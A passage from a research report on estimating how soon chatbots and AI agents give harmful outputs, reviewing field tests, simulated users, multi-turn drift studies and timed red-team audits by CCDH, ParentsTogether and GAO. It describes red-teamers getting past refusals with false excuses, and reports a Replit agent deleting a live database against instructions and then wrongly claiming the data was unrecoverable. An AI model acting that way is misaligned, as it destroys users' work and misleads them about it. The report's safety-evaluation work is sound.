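Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which sometimes identifies a statement in its answer as false. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without the reasoning, the average error for dishonesty and similar misconduct rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

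The main advantage of public logs is that anyone can use them to test different companies' models on the same messages. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat messages to 15 models from four developers and used an OpenAI model to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of those models in the same order. The researchers warn that their judge may favor OpenAI's models, and that both methods may largely measure how good a model is in general. They also had real failure rates only for OpenAI's models, so nobody knows whether WildChat forecasts are equally accurate for other companies' models.

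### Recruited participants

Evaluators can also pay people to use an unreleased system and record everything from the first message. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this field testing and uses it in its program for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST designed the tests partly to show "whether, how often, and for whom" using a system has good or bad effects.

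*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organizations. Each application had one or more of three jobs: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, or planning a trip. The jobs were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. Plot spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information.

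The instructions for field testers, which NIST (2025) published with the results, are close to this report's definition of ordinary use. Testers first chatted about any topic they liked. They then worked on each job, for as many messages as they wanted, until they felt they had the information they needed. Red teamers worked on the same jobs but were told to break the applications' guardrails, the rules about what each one may tell the user. An application broke a guardrail if it released forbidden information or refused to give permitted information.

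NIST published example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The applications performed different tasks, so the scores are comparable only within each column.

| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail violations, red teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Guardrail violations, field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |
| Overall score, red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
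| Overall score, field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Guardrail scores were lower in field testing for all three applications, but only slightly for the trip planner. The TV guide did worse overall in field testing than in red teaming because its field testers found it unsatisfying and incomplete. They gave it the lowest possible risk score for revealing spoilers, but NIST's annotators gave its field tests 3.26 for guardrail violations. The annotators' score may partly reflect information that the guide wrongly withheld. Testers might also fail to recognize a spoiler for a series they hadn't seen.

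These scores don't measure how often violations occur or how soon the first one appears. In a calibrated set of judgments, annotators found a guardrail violation in 49 cases and none in 218, but those counts combine field testing with red teaming and fixed prompts, so they don't give a rate for ordinary users. The recorded sessions could in principle provide that rate and show the turn at which each first violation occurred. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

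Studies with recruited participants can reveal failures that testing a model alone would miss. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. Most participants consulted one of three models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group.

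Part of the problem was that people left out details. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only some of the necessary information. Similar messages could also get very different answers. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in almost the same way, and the model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second answer is an incidental failure, and a test that gave the model the whole case description might never have produced it.

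The models in this study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and the participants were neither ill nor frightened. Recruiting enough people to observe rare failures is also expensive. If all 1,298 participants had each spent 300 turns with a chatbot that had GPT-5.4's rate of self-harm failures, the researchers would have expected about 14 such failures in nearly 390,000 turns. Even that estimate assumes that participants would raise self-harm as often as ChatGPT's users do.

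### Simulated users

A language model can simulate thousands of users overnight, each from the first message, so researchers can measure the time to first harmful output for every one. But simulated users behave differently from real people, usually in ways that are easier for the tested system to handle.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, with an automated agent. They gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. On a 100-point index of how closely users' behavior and ratings matched those of real people, the best simulator scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

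Simulated users tended to be polite and to supply all the details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. To correct such differences, the researchers described them in one simulator's instructions. Some features became more realistic, but the simulator's score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

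These results suggest that simulated users would make the time to first harmful output look too long. At the success rates above, and if tasks were independent, the agent's first failure would come after an average of 2.7 tasks with people and 4.5 with the most favorable simulator. The bias could differ for harmful outputs, though, since they are not the same as failed bookings. A simulated user who reveals more emotion than a real one might even prompt more harmful replies.

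*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in a wider range of chats. It compared 1,000 real conversations with seven simulators' attempts at the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, playing a character designed for the task, wrote 2,102. Simulated users also gave more praise and disclosed more about themselves. A simulator trained on real users' messages was closer to real behavior on most measures, but it wrote too little, at 90 words per conversation.

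Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with simulated patients, who identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. The simulated patients' results also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and medical problem, they either all chose the right course of action or all chose the wrong one. How well they identified the conditions in each case was unrelated to how well real participants did. A survival curve from simulated users could be too high, and it could also have the wrong shape because it would miss much of the variation between people.

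*SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people in evaluations of assistants. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) mentions work by Kirk and colleagues in which participants and their simulated "twins" showed similar trends. Simulators may therefore be more useful for comparing models than for estimating how long people would go without a failure. Zhou and colleagues suggest using them for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the models rank in the same order.

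### Sampling small groups at high risk

A random sample contains few members of a small group, even if that group bears most of the risk. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the population into groups, or strata, and sampling each one separately. The evaluator then weights each group by its real share of the population. If group *g* makes up a share *W<sub>g</sub>* of users and has the survival curve *S<sub>g</sub>*(*t*), the curve for all users is

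*S*(*t*) = Σ *W<sub>g</sub>* *S<sub>g</sub>*(*t*).

In the earlier example, 1% of users carried all the risk of a self-harm failure, and about 33% of this high-risk group got through 300 turns without a failure. A random sample of 10,000 users would include about 100 people from the group, so the estimate of 33% would have a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. Sampling 5,000 people from the high-risk group and 5,000 from everyone else would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. Pooling the two halves without weights would give an estimate that 66% of all users get through 300 turns without a failure. Weighting them by their shares of all users, 1% and 99%, gives the correct figure of 99.3%.

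As with importance sampling, the weights have to be right. If the high-risk group were really 2% of users, the share of all users with a failure would be twice the estimate, but the share within that group would not change.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people from different demographic groups to see whom simulated users represent. They sought about 40 people for each combination of age with dialect or country, in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An automated shopping agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates with simulated users differed from those with real users by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who relied on simulated users would have missed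 much of the difference between the two groups.

Forty people are enough to detect common problems but not rare ones. If none of the 40 received a harmful output, an evaluator could be 95% confident only that no more than about 7% of the group they were drawn from would receive one over the same amount of use. The researchers could find just 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over, and people in a mental health crisis would be even harder to recruit. It would also be unethical to expose them to an untested chatbot just to see whether it harmed them.

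Production traffic includes vulnerable users, but to identify them a developer would have to infer from private messages who is suicidal or has an eating disorder. Sampling conversations by subject is less intrusive than labeling individuals, but it misses vulnerable people who have not mentioned their condition. It also gives only the rate of harmful output in sensitive conversations, not the time until a vulnerable user first receives it, unless the developer links each person's conversations.

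Simulation avoids the risk to participants and the loss of privacy. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tests chatbots with simulated teenagers who discuss their mental health for up to 20 exchanges. To choose a model to play the teenagers, four clinicians compared two candidates across 10 conversations, without knowing which model had written each one. They judged whether the messages sounded like a teenager's, which is weaker evidence of realism than a comparison with real teenagers' conversations.

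*VERA-MH* (2026), a safety evaluation that uses simulated people in distress, explains why even experts' judgments of realism are hard to interpret. Clinicians may compare the messages with what they hear in therapy, where people are usually much less direct than they are with chatbots. Simulated patients may also reproduce stereotypes, especially when a character belongs to several minority groups. A time measured with such characters is useful for finding failures before any real patient encounters them, but it is weak evidence of how long a real patient would be safe.

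## Failures that come late in conversations and tasks

Many of the calculations so far give every turn the same chance of a harmful output, but that chance probably changes as a conversation goes on. A language model's reply depends on the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, so a small concession can lead to a larger one. The user's needs can also change. An anxious person may feel better after a reassuring reply, then need stronger reassurance an hour later. Users also reveal more about themselves over time, so a question about medicine that looks harmless at turn 3 may be alarming at turn 30 if the user has since mentioned wanting to die.

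### Two chatbots with the same first turn

Suppose two chatbots each have a one-in-1,000 chance that their first reply in a conversation is harmful. Chatbot A's hazard stays at that level. Chatbot B's rises by one in 1,000 with every turn, so it is 1% at turn 10 and 5% at turn 50.

| Turns into one conversation | Chatbot A: no harmful reply yet | Chatbot B: no harmful reply yet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
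| 10 | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 27.3% |

The median time to the first harmful reply is 693 turns for A and 37 for B, but they would appear equally safe in a test of first replies.

How people divide their turns into conversations also matters for B. If someone splits 50 turns into ten conversations of five turns each, and the hazard resets to its starting level each time, the chance of getting no harmful reply is 86%, compared with 27% for a single 50-turn conversation. For A it is 95% either way. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, describes how Microsoft used this effect in 2023, temporarily capping the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot after finding that long ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

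### Wrong answers under repeated challenge

Li and colleagues estimated how the risk of a wrong answer, rather than a harmful one, changes from turn to turn. They asked nine models 700 questions from 39 academic subjects and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. They then challenged that answer up to eight times, with anything from mild doubt to social pressure. This produced 36,951 turns.

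Li and colleagues compared several kinds of survival model. A Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each feature of the conversation, such as its subject. An accelerated failure time model stretches or shrinks the time to failure. The accelerated models had about half the prediction error of the Cox models, partly because a Cox model assumes each feature has the same effect at every turn, but the effects of some of the most important features changed over the conversation. Li and colleagues conclude that the risk accelerates as the pressure continues, even though the average hazard in a mixed group tends to fall over time.

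Abrupt changes in meaning from one challenge to the next were associated with a much higher hazard. More total change over a conversation appeared to be protective, but this result is harder to trust because a conversation has to last to accumulate change, which could by itself produce the pattern in the accelerated models. Li and colleagues consider the effect genuine because the Cox models show it too. Yet they also describe the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk ones.

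These times don't show how soon a chatbot would harm anyone, and ordinary users rarely dispute a correct answer eight times. An analyst can still use the method by substituting a harmful output for the wrong answer and checking whether the hazard stays constant.

Li and colleagues also built a monitor that estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns. In 140 conversations set aside for testing, it gave a warning before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead, and a false warning in 19% of those that didn't. The monitor would be much less useful for rare harms. If one conversation in 1,000 led to a harmful output, the same accuracy would produce about 250 false warnings for every correct one.

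### Persistent requests for harmful information

Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied harmful replies directly in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They used two opening requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the tested model played a user who kept pursuing the same aim, and a classifier, Llama Guard 4, judged every reply.

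Conversation depth counts messages from both sides, so depths of 11 and 101 correspond to the chatbot's 6th and 51st replies. For the shorter conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message and followed all 2,048 resulting paths, then repeated this ten times for each model and request. For the longer ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations per model and request. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier judged safe.

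| Model and request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These figures give only an upper limit on survival, because an unsafe 51st reply may follow dozens of earlier unsafe ones. A conversation with no failure in its first six replies must have a safe sixth reply, so at most 46% of GPT-OSS-20B's medical conversations can have got that far without one. In every row, most of the decline had happened by the sixth reply, so a test of six replies would have revealed most of the problem that a test of one would have missed.

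As the conversations went on, the classifier tended to rate the simulated user's messages as safer while the chatbot's replies got worse, so increasingly blatant requests probably don't fully explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions, which remain in the conversation, make later ones more likely. They caution that an innocent-looking follow-up may still serve the harmful aim, and that the hostile conversation around each reply may affect the classifier's verdicts. They tested only small open-weight models on two requests. These are adversarial failures, since the simulated user was trying to get harmful information, and replies may worsen at a very different speed for ordinary users.

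### Turns until a mental health chatbot crosses a boundary

People in distress can push a chatbot toward a bad reply without meaning to. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted the turns until a chatbot first crossed a boundary, such as promising that the user would definitely be fine, acting as the user's therapist or endorsing a harmful belief. GPT-5.2 played 50 invented patients and judged the replies. Each patient talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns, stopping at the first breach.

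In one version of the test, the patients followed a prewritten path from everyday worries to more difficult demands. The chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3% of these conversations, after an average of 9.21 turns. In the other version, the patients adapted to each reply and pressed harder wherever the chatbot had softened. The chatbots crossed a boundary in almost the same share of conversations, 88%, but after an average of only 4.64 turns. A survival figure for turn 20 alone would not have shown this difference in timing.

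The averages leave out conversations without a breach, which can make a chatbot look worse than it is. On the prewritten path, Grok-3 had the earliest average breach, at 8.69 turns, but also the fewest breaches (78% of conversations). DeepSeek-Chat's average was 9.14 turns, but 98% of its conversations had a breach. If conversations without a breach count as 20 turns, the average is about 11.2 turns for both Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 9.4 for DeepSeek-Chat.

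The patients' profiles required them to escalate, so these times are probably much shorter than those of real patients. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating the results as estimates of risk in the population. The standard for a breach is also strict. On the prewritten path, 56.5% of the breaches were overconfident reassurances, and approval of self-harm was uncommon. The times would have been much longer if only approval of self-harm had counted as a breach.

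*SAFE-Teen* gives better evidence that the user's behavior changes the risk, because it compares copies of the same conversation. The researchers ran conversations between chatbots and a simulated teenager. When a chatbot refused something, set a limit, or suggested getting help from someone else, they copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager. They tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations based on 106 scenarios written by clinicians.

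When the teenager used emotional pressure to keep asking, the failure rate rose by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 points for mental health diagnoses and 9.7 points for medication advice. When the teenager turned down outside help, the rate of failures involving emotional dependence on the chatbot rose by 17.6 points. Adding an instruction that described the user as a teenager and told the chatbot to put safety first cut that increase to 1.6 points. Even with the instruction, emotional pressure raised the failure rate for mental health diagnoses by 9.9 points.

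Some models' saved reasoning suggests how this happens. In 6% of the cases examined, the model identified a risk in its reasoning but decided to skip or postpone a step the safety standard required, almost always because the teenager had already refused it. An automated grader judged 68% of those replies to be failures. A person in crisis who turns down help once may therefore get fewer offers of it later, when the danger is just as great.

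A failure can also come late because the warning signs appear late. *TherapyProbe* (2026) reports that three chatbots passed tests in which a user stated a crisis directly, but all failed when simulated users revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. The program was searching for failures, so its results don't show how often this would happen.

Even 20 turns is short compared with some real cases. Morrin and colleagues describe a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. They note that newer multi-turn tests often use about five turns, and propose checking these against much longer conversations. They also suggest estimating how many turns pass before the first sign of high risk. Because transcripts don't reliably show a person's state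 of mind, they propose asking participants afterward about their certainty, agitation and sleep.

### Why OpenAI's forecasts may not need extra turns

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

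OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. Morrin and colleagues describe a graph from this work that covers up to 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable. This suggests that developers can reduce the decline. But 95% reliability per reply would be much weaker than 95% reliability per conversation. If each of 40 replies independently had a 95% chance of being safe, only 13% of conversations would have no failure.

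OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update that addressed warning signs spread across separate conversations. It uses short, temporary notes to carry serious safety concerns from one conversation to another. Starting a new conversation may stop a model's earlier concessions from affecting its replies, as in the example of chatbot B, but it can also remove information that would have made the model more careful.

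OpenAI's own forecasting research seems to suggest otherwise. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. One likely reason is that replaying a single turn already captures much of the effect of length. Each randomly chosen message is replayed with the earlier conversation included, so the estimated rate covers late turns in proportion to how common they are.

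Failures late in long conversations may also have little effect on the average. Suppose the failure rate is one in 10,000 turns up to turn 50 of a conversation and ten times as high after that. If only 1% of all turns come after turn 50, the increase raises the overall rate by just 9%, which is small for a method whose median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But for someone who has a 200-turn conversation, it raises the chance of at least one failure from 2% to 14%.

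Replaying one turn could still miss a new model's own drift, because the old model wrote the earlier replies. Simulating several turns should reveal that drift, so the lack of improvement suggests that the drift was small for the models and categories studied, or that the simulated turns were too unrealistic to produce it.

Developers could get more direct evidence by grouping graded production traffic by position in the conversation and publishing the failure rate at each position. A higher rate at later turns would not prove that length was the cause, because people in distress may talk for longer. Researchers could separate these two explanations by giving a model the same late message with and without the earlier conversation, as long as the message still made sense on its own.

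### Damage during routine computer tasks

For an agent that operates a computer, the harmful output is usually a damaging action, such as deleting a file or exposing private data. The time until it happens is better measured in actions or tasks than in turns. If each action had a one-in-10,000 chance of doing damage and a task took 300 actions, about 3% of tasks would involve damage, and half of users would have experienced damage by their 24th task.

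The hazard may also jump partway through a task. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior. An agent might work safely until a command fails, then take a dangerous shortcut. A short test in which every tool works would not reveal this behavior.

An agent can cause harm even when the user's instruction is harmless. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested agents on tasks that began with an entirely benign instruction and became dangerous only as the agent carried them out. Claude 4.5 models completed the harmful action in nearly half of the tasks. Every task contained a danger by design, so an evaluator would need to know how often similar dangers arise in everyday work to estimate a rate for ordinary users from this figure.

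In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that lead an agent to cause accidental damage. A program repeatedly reworded ordinary computer tasks, using the agent's behavior as feedback, while keeping the wording realistic and harmless. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, the search led to harmful behavior from up to 72.5% of its starting points for operating-system tasks and 60.8% for tasks involving several applications. In one example, a user wanted an account with limited access, and the agent changed the login settings for the whole machine, which made it easier to attack. These percentages measure how often a deliberate search succeeded, so they are likely far higher than the share of everyday tasks that go wrong.

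The study excludes simple mistakes, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", because the researchers wanted to study cases in which the agent deliberately took a harmful course. That makes sense for alignment research, but a user who loses a file suffers the same loss either way. A measure of time to first harmful action should include both accidental and deliberate harm, and could report them separately.

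In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a Replit coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted the application's live database about nine days into the project, although he had told it not to make changes without permission. It also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

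Lemkin's time to first database deletion was about nine days. A single case can't show how often this happens, because nobody has reported how many similar projects ended without a deletion. But Replit's response shows that the time depends on more than the model. If the agent had run the same command on a development copy, Lemkin would have lost some work but kept his live data. An evaluator who reports a time for an agent should therefore state which systems the agent could change and which actions needed a person's approval.

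## Timed tests by researchers posing as users

The closest published uses of time to first harmful output come from campaign groups and government auditors. Their researchers open accounts as invented users, use a product, and record what harmful material appears and sometimes how soon. These tests need no help from the developer and usually cover the finished product with its filters in place. But how well a figure such as "two minutes" applies to real users depends on who the researchers pretended to be and what they typed.

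### A precedent on TikTok

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the group behind the timed ChatGPT sessions described earlier, had already tried a similar format on TikTok. For CCDH's *Deadly by Design* (2022), researchers opened eight accounts registered to 13-year-olds, two each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Four of the accounts had "loseweight" in their usernames, to represent teenagers vulnerable to eating disorders, and the other four had ordinary usernames. The researchers recorded the first 30 minutes of recommended videos on each account. They watched each video about body image, mental health or eating disorders for 10 seconds and liked it, and skipped everything else.

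CCDH writes in its introduction that TikTok recommended suicide content within 2.6 minutes and eating disorder content within eight minutes. Those are the fastest times among the four standard accounts, not averages. In two hours of combined viewing, these accounts received six videos about self-harm or suicide, an average of one every 20 minutes. If such videos arrived at random at that rate, the average wait for an account's first would be 20 minutes, but the fastest of four accounts would receive one within 2.6 minutes about 41% of the time. CCDH also writes that harmful videos appeared within 30 minutes "in most tests", which suggests that at least one account received none. A survival curve would have to include any such account as a censored run.

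Comparing the two groups of accounts is more informative. The "loseweight" accounts received 109 videos about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide, and the standard accounts received 35. For self-harm and suicide alone, the counts were 74 and 6. But each group had only four accounts, and because TikTok's recommendations build on what a user has already watched, one or two accounts could have supplied most of the total. CCDH also defined harm broadly, including educational and recovery videos because its researchers could not reliably judge a video's intent.

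On TikTok, a user can receive harmful material without asking for anything. Amnesty International's *TikTok still steering vulnerable children and young people* describes a test with three accounts registered to 13-year-olds in France, and reports what appeared within five minutes, before the researchers had signaled any preference. With a chatbot, someone has to write the first message, and in a test that person is a researcher.

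### Two minutes with ChatGPT

*Fake Friend*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's August 2025 study of ChatGPT, used three invented teenagers: Bridget, who was depressed and had suicidal thoughts; Sophie, who was fixated on losing weight; and Brad, who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Researchers used the free version of ChatGPT with GPT-4o and counted an answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behavior.

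| Persona | First harmful reply | Later harmful replies that the group timed |
|---|---|---|
| Bridget | 2 minutes: advice on self-harm | 40 to 72 minutes: overdose information, a suicide plan and suicide notes |
| Sophie | 20 minutes: a dangerously restrictive diet | 25 and 42 minutes: hiding eating habits, appetite-suppressing drugs |
| Brad | 2 minutes: a plan for getting drunk | 12 and 40 minutes: mixing substances, hiding drunkenness at school |

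The testers strongly influenced these times. Of their 60 prepared prompts, 45 drew a harmful answer in the app. If every prompt had a 75% chance of doing so, a tester would get a harmful answer by the second prompt 94% of the time. The difference between Sophie's 20 minutes and the two minutes for the others may reflect how soon the tester asked a question that ChatGPT would answer badly.

The testers also set their own pace. Twenty prompts in two hours would leave six minutes for each, including time to read the answer and explore further. ChatGPT often ended its answers by offering more help, and the researchers accepted when they thought this could produce a new kind of harmful content. A real teenager might also accept such offers, but not for that reason.

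When ChatGPT refused, the researchers asked again with a simple excuse. Many teenagers would probably think of a similar excuse, but under the distinction drawn earlier, a reply obtained with a false excuse counts as an adversarial failure.

Each persona also had only one timed run. Even if the chance of a harmful reply stayed the same from minute to minute, a single time of two minutes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average from about half a minute to 79 minutes. The group also tested the same prompts repeatedly, and about half the replies were harmful, which makes it unlikely that the bad answers were flukes. But those replies came through ChatGPT's API, which lets software send prompts directly to a model, and they have no times attached.

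Fewer prompts also drew a harmful reply through the API than in the timed conversations in the app (36 of 60, compared with 45), even though each prompt was tried 20 times through the API. CCDH suggests that hidden instructions in the app may have made the model more compliant. The earlier messages in each conversation and the researchers' excuses for asking could also explain the difference.

CCDH describes its conversations as "simple interactions" and argues that technology executives would be wrong to dismiss the results as "rare misuse", because the outputs were reproducible and easy to obtain. That is a good answer to the charge that making ChatGPT fail took special effort, but it doesn't show how often 13-year-olds ask such questions. The group cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, but most of them may never have asked about overdoses. The study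 supports the claim that a teenager who asked GPT-4o these questions would probably soon have received a dangerous answer. Some vulnerable teenagers probably ask similar questions, since the researchers based Bridget's prompts partly on self-harm forums.

OpenAI acknowledged that month that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This might help explain a suicide plan after 65 minutes, but it hardly explains a harmful answer after two. On prompts about the same subjects, 53% of responses from the newer GPT-5 contained harmful content, compared with 43% for GPT-4, according to CCDH slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union website. Such percentages can at least be used to compare two models on the same questions, which is not possible with three timings from single runs.

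### Harmful replies per hour on Character.AI

On Character.AI, users talk to bots that play celebrities, fictional characters or invented people. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) reports 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours of conversation, or about 13 an hour. The campaign group's adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15. For each child, they chose 10 bots that suited the child's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions.

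The researchers first spent 15 minutes with each of the 50 bots and told it the child's age within the first five. They then dropped the bots that gave only perfunctory replies and talked to each of the remaining 26 for 30 to 60 minutes. About three quarters of the 50 hours therefore went to bots they had selected for being inventive and curious. Children may also spend longer with such bots, but the selection makes the rate of 13 an hour a poor estimate for Character.AI as a whole.

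Grooming and sexual exploitation made up 296 of the harmful replies. Another 173 involved emotional manipulation, such as bots claiming to be human or to feel abandoned when the child was away. The remaining 200 involved violence or self-harm, risks to mental health, and racism or hate speech. In some conversations the researchers raised a sensitive subject to see how the bot would respond, while in others the bot raised it. A separate count of the cases where bots introduced sexual or violent material unprompted would be the study's most relevant result for ordinary users, because those cases would be clear examples of incidental failure.

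A rate per hour also can't show how long a child would typically go without a harmful reply. If harmful replies had arrived at a constant rate of 13 an hour in every conversation, only about 4% of 15-minute conversations would have been free of them. But a sexual role-play can produce dozens of harmful replies in a row, so a few conversations could account for much of the total while many others contained none. ParentsTogether Action published full transcripts, so another researcher could find the first harmful reply in each conversation and draw a survival curve, measuring time in turns.

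### Testers who played attackers

In March 2026, CCDH and the broadcaster CNN published a test in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland who were a danger to other people. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that they tested 10 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Character.AI, in 18 scenarios during November and December 2025. According to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, each scenario had two prompts signaling that the user might be violent and two asking for practical help. The researchers ran every combination twice and assessed 720 replies.

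The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reported that, on average, the chatbots enabled violence about three quarters of the time and discouraged it in 12% of cases. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every test, while Claude refused practical help in 49 of 72 replies. Some of the requests, such as where to buy a knife, would be harmless from most people, and answering them was a failure only because of the messages that came before. The test therefore measured whether a chatbot connected a question with those earlier messages.

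CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that a user could move from a vague violent impulse to a detailed plan "within minutes", GMA Network reported. The script largely determined this timing, because a user who sends four short prompts will finish within minutes whatever the chatbot does. The first request for help came in the third prompt. If each request had a 75% chance of success, most of the simulated attackers would have received their first harmful reply at that prompt, the earliest possible point.

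For *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University team made 420 multi-turn attempts to obtain content in six categories of harm taken from a proposed Canadian online safety law. The team did not time the attempts. In 145 of them (35%), the product generated the harmful content in full. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the API and the public website, and Meta AI through its website only.

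| Product | Success rate through the API | Success rate on the public website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Meta AI | Not tested | 5% |

Attempts through the API succeeded 2% of the time against Haiku, Claude's smaller model. ChatGPT was safer on its website than through its API, the opposite of what CCDH found with GPT-4o in 2025. But the website mostly served a smaller model than the one Steel and colleagues tested through the API, and sometimes a stronger one, so they could not tell whether the model or the extra safeguards made the difference. An API test is therefore an unreliable substitute for timing the product people use, and can make it look either safer or less safe than it is.

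Meta AI was among the worst performers in the earlier CCDH and CNN test but was the most resistant website that Steel and colleagues reported on. The two studies used different requests and standards, which may explain much of the difference. Meta had also announced a fix after the earlier test. A published time or rate may describe a product that no longer exists, so it should be reported with the test date and model version.

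The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, also timed its covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, described in *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the office to investigate how people could misuse commercial AI, according to Mascaro (2026) in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. Two of the chatbots produced plans for bombings intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. All four triggered a safeguard at some point, such as a refusal or an account suspension, but GAO's staff got past them. The staff then checked through research, surveillance and interviews with experts that the plans were feasible.

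Each chatbot produced a complete attack plan in less than 12 hours. This is only an upper limit, so the actual times could have been 30 minutes or 11 hours, and GAO notes that they could vary with the topic and the user's experience. By most safety standards, the first harmful reply would have come before the complete plan. All four attempts succeeded, but four are too few to show precisely how often such an attempt succeeds. Even if they were a random sample of independent attempts, a success rate as low as 47% would be consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

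GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies objected that the test had no control group to show whether a search engine would have provided the same material. The objection is valid for the time savings, because GAO could not measure them without also timing people who used only a search engine. It is weaker against the finding that the safeguards failed, because a safeguard meant to stop a chatbot from planning a bombing has failed if the chatbot plans one, even if the same material is available elsewhere.

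The companies also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the tests. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid American account, which the company treats as lower risk and moderates differently. If so, the results might not apply to free accounts, and a test of ordinary users would need to include both types of account.

### How close the personas come to ordinary users

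Sorting the tests by persona shows how little of this evidence concerns people with ordinary purposes.

| Test | Persona | Did the testers seek harmful material? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, standard accounts | Ordinary teenager interested in body image and mental health | No, but they liked related videos | Minutes to the first harmful video |
| TikTok, "loseweight" accounts | Vulnerable teenager | No, but they liked related videos | Harmful videos in 30 minutes |
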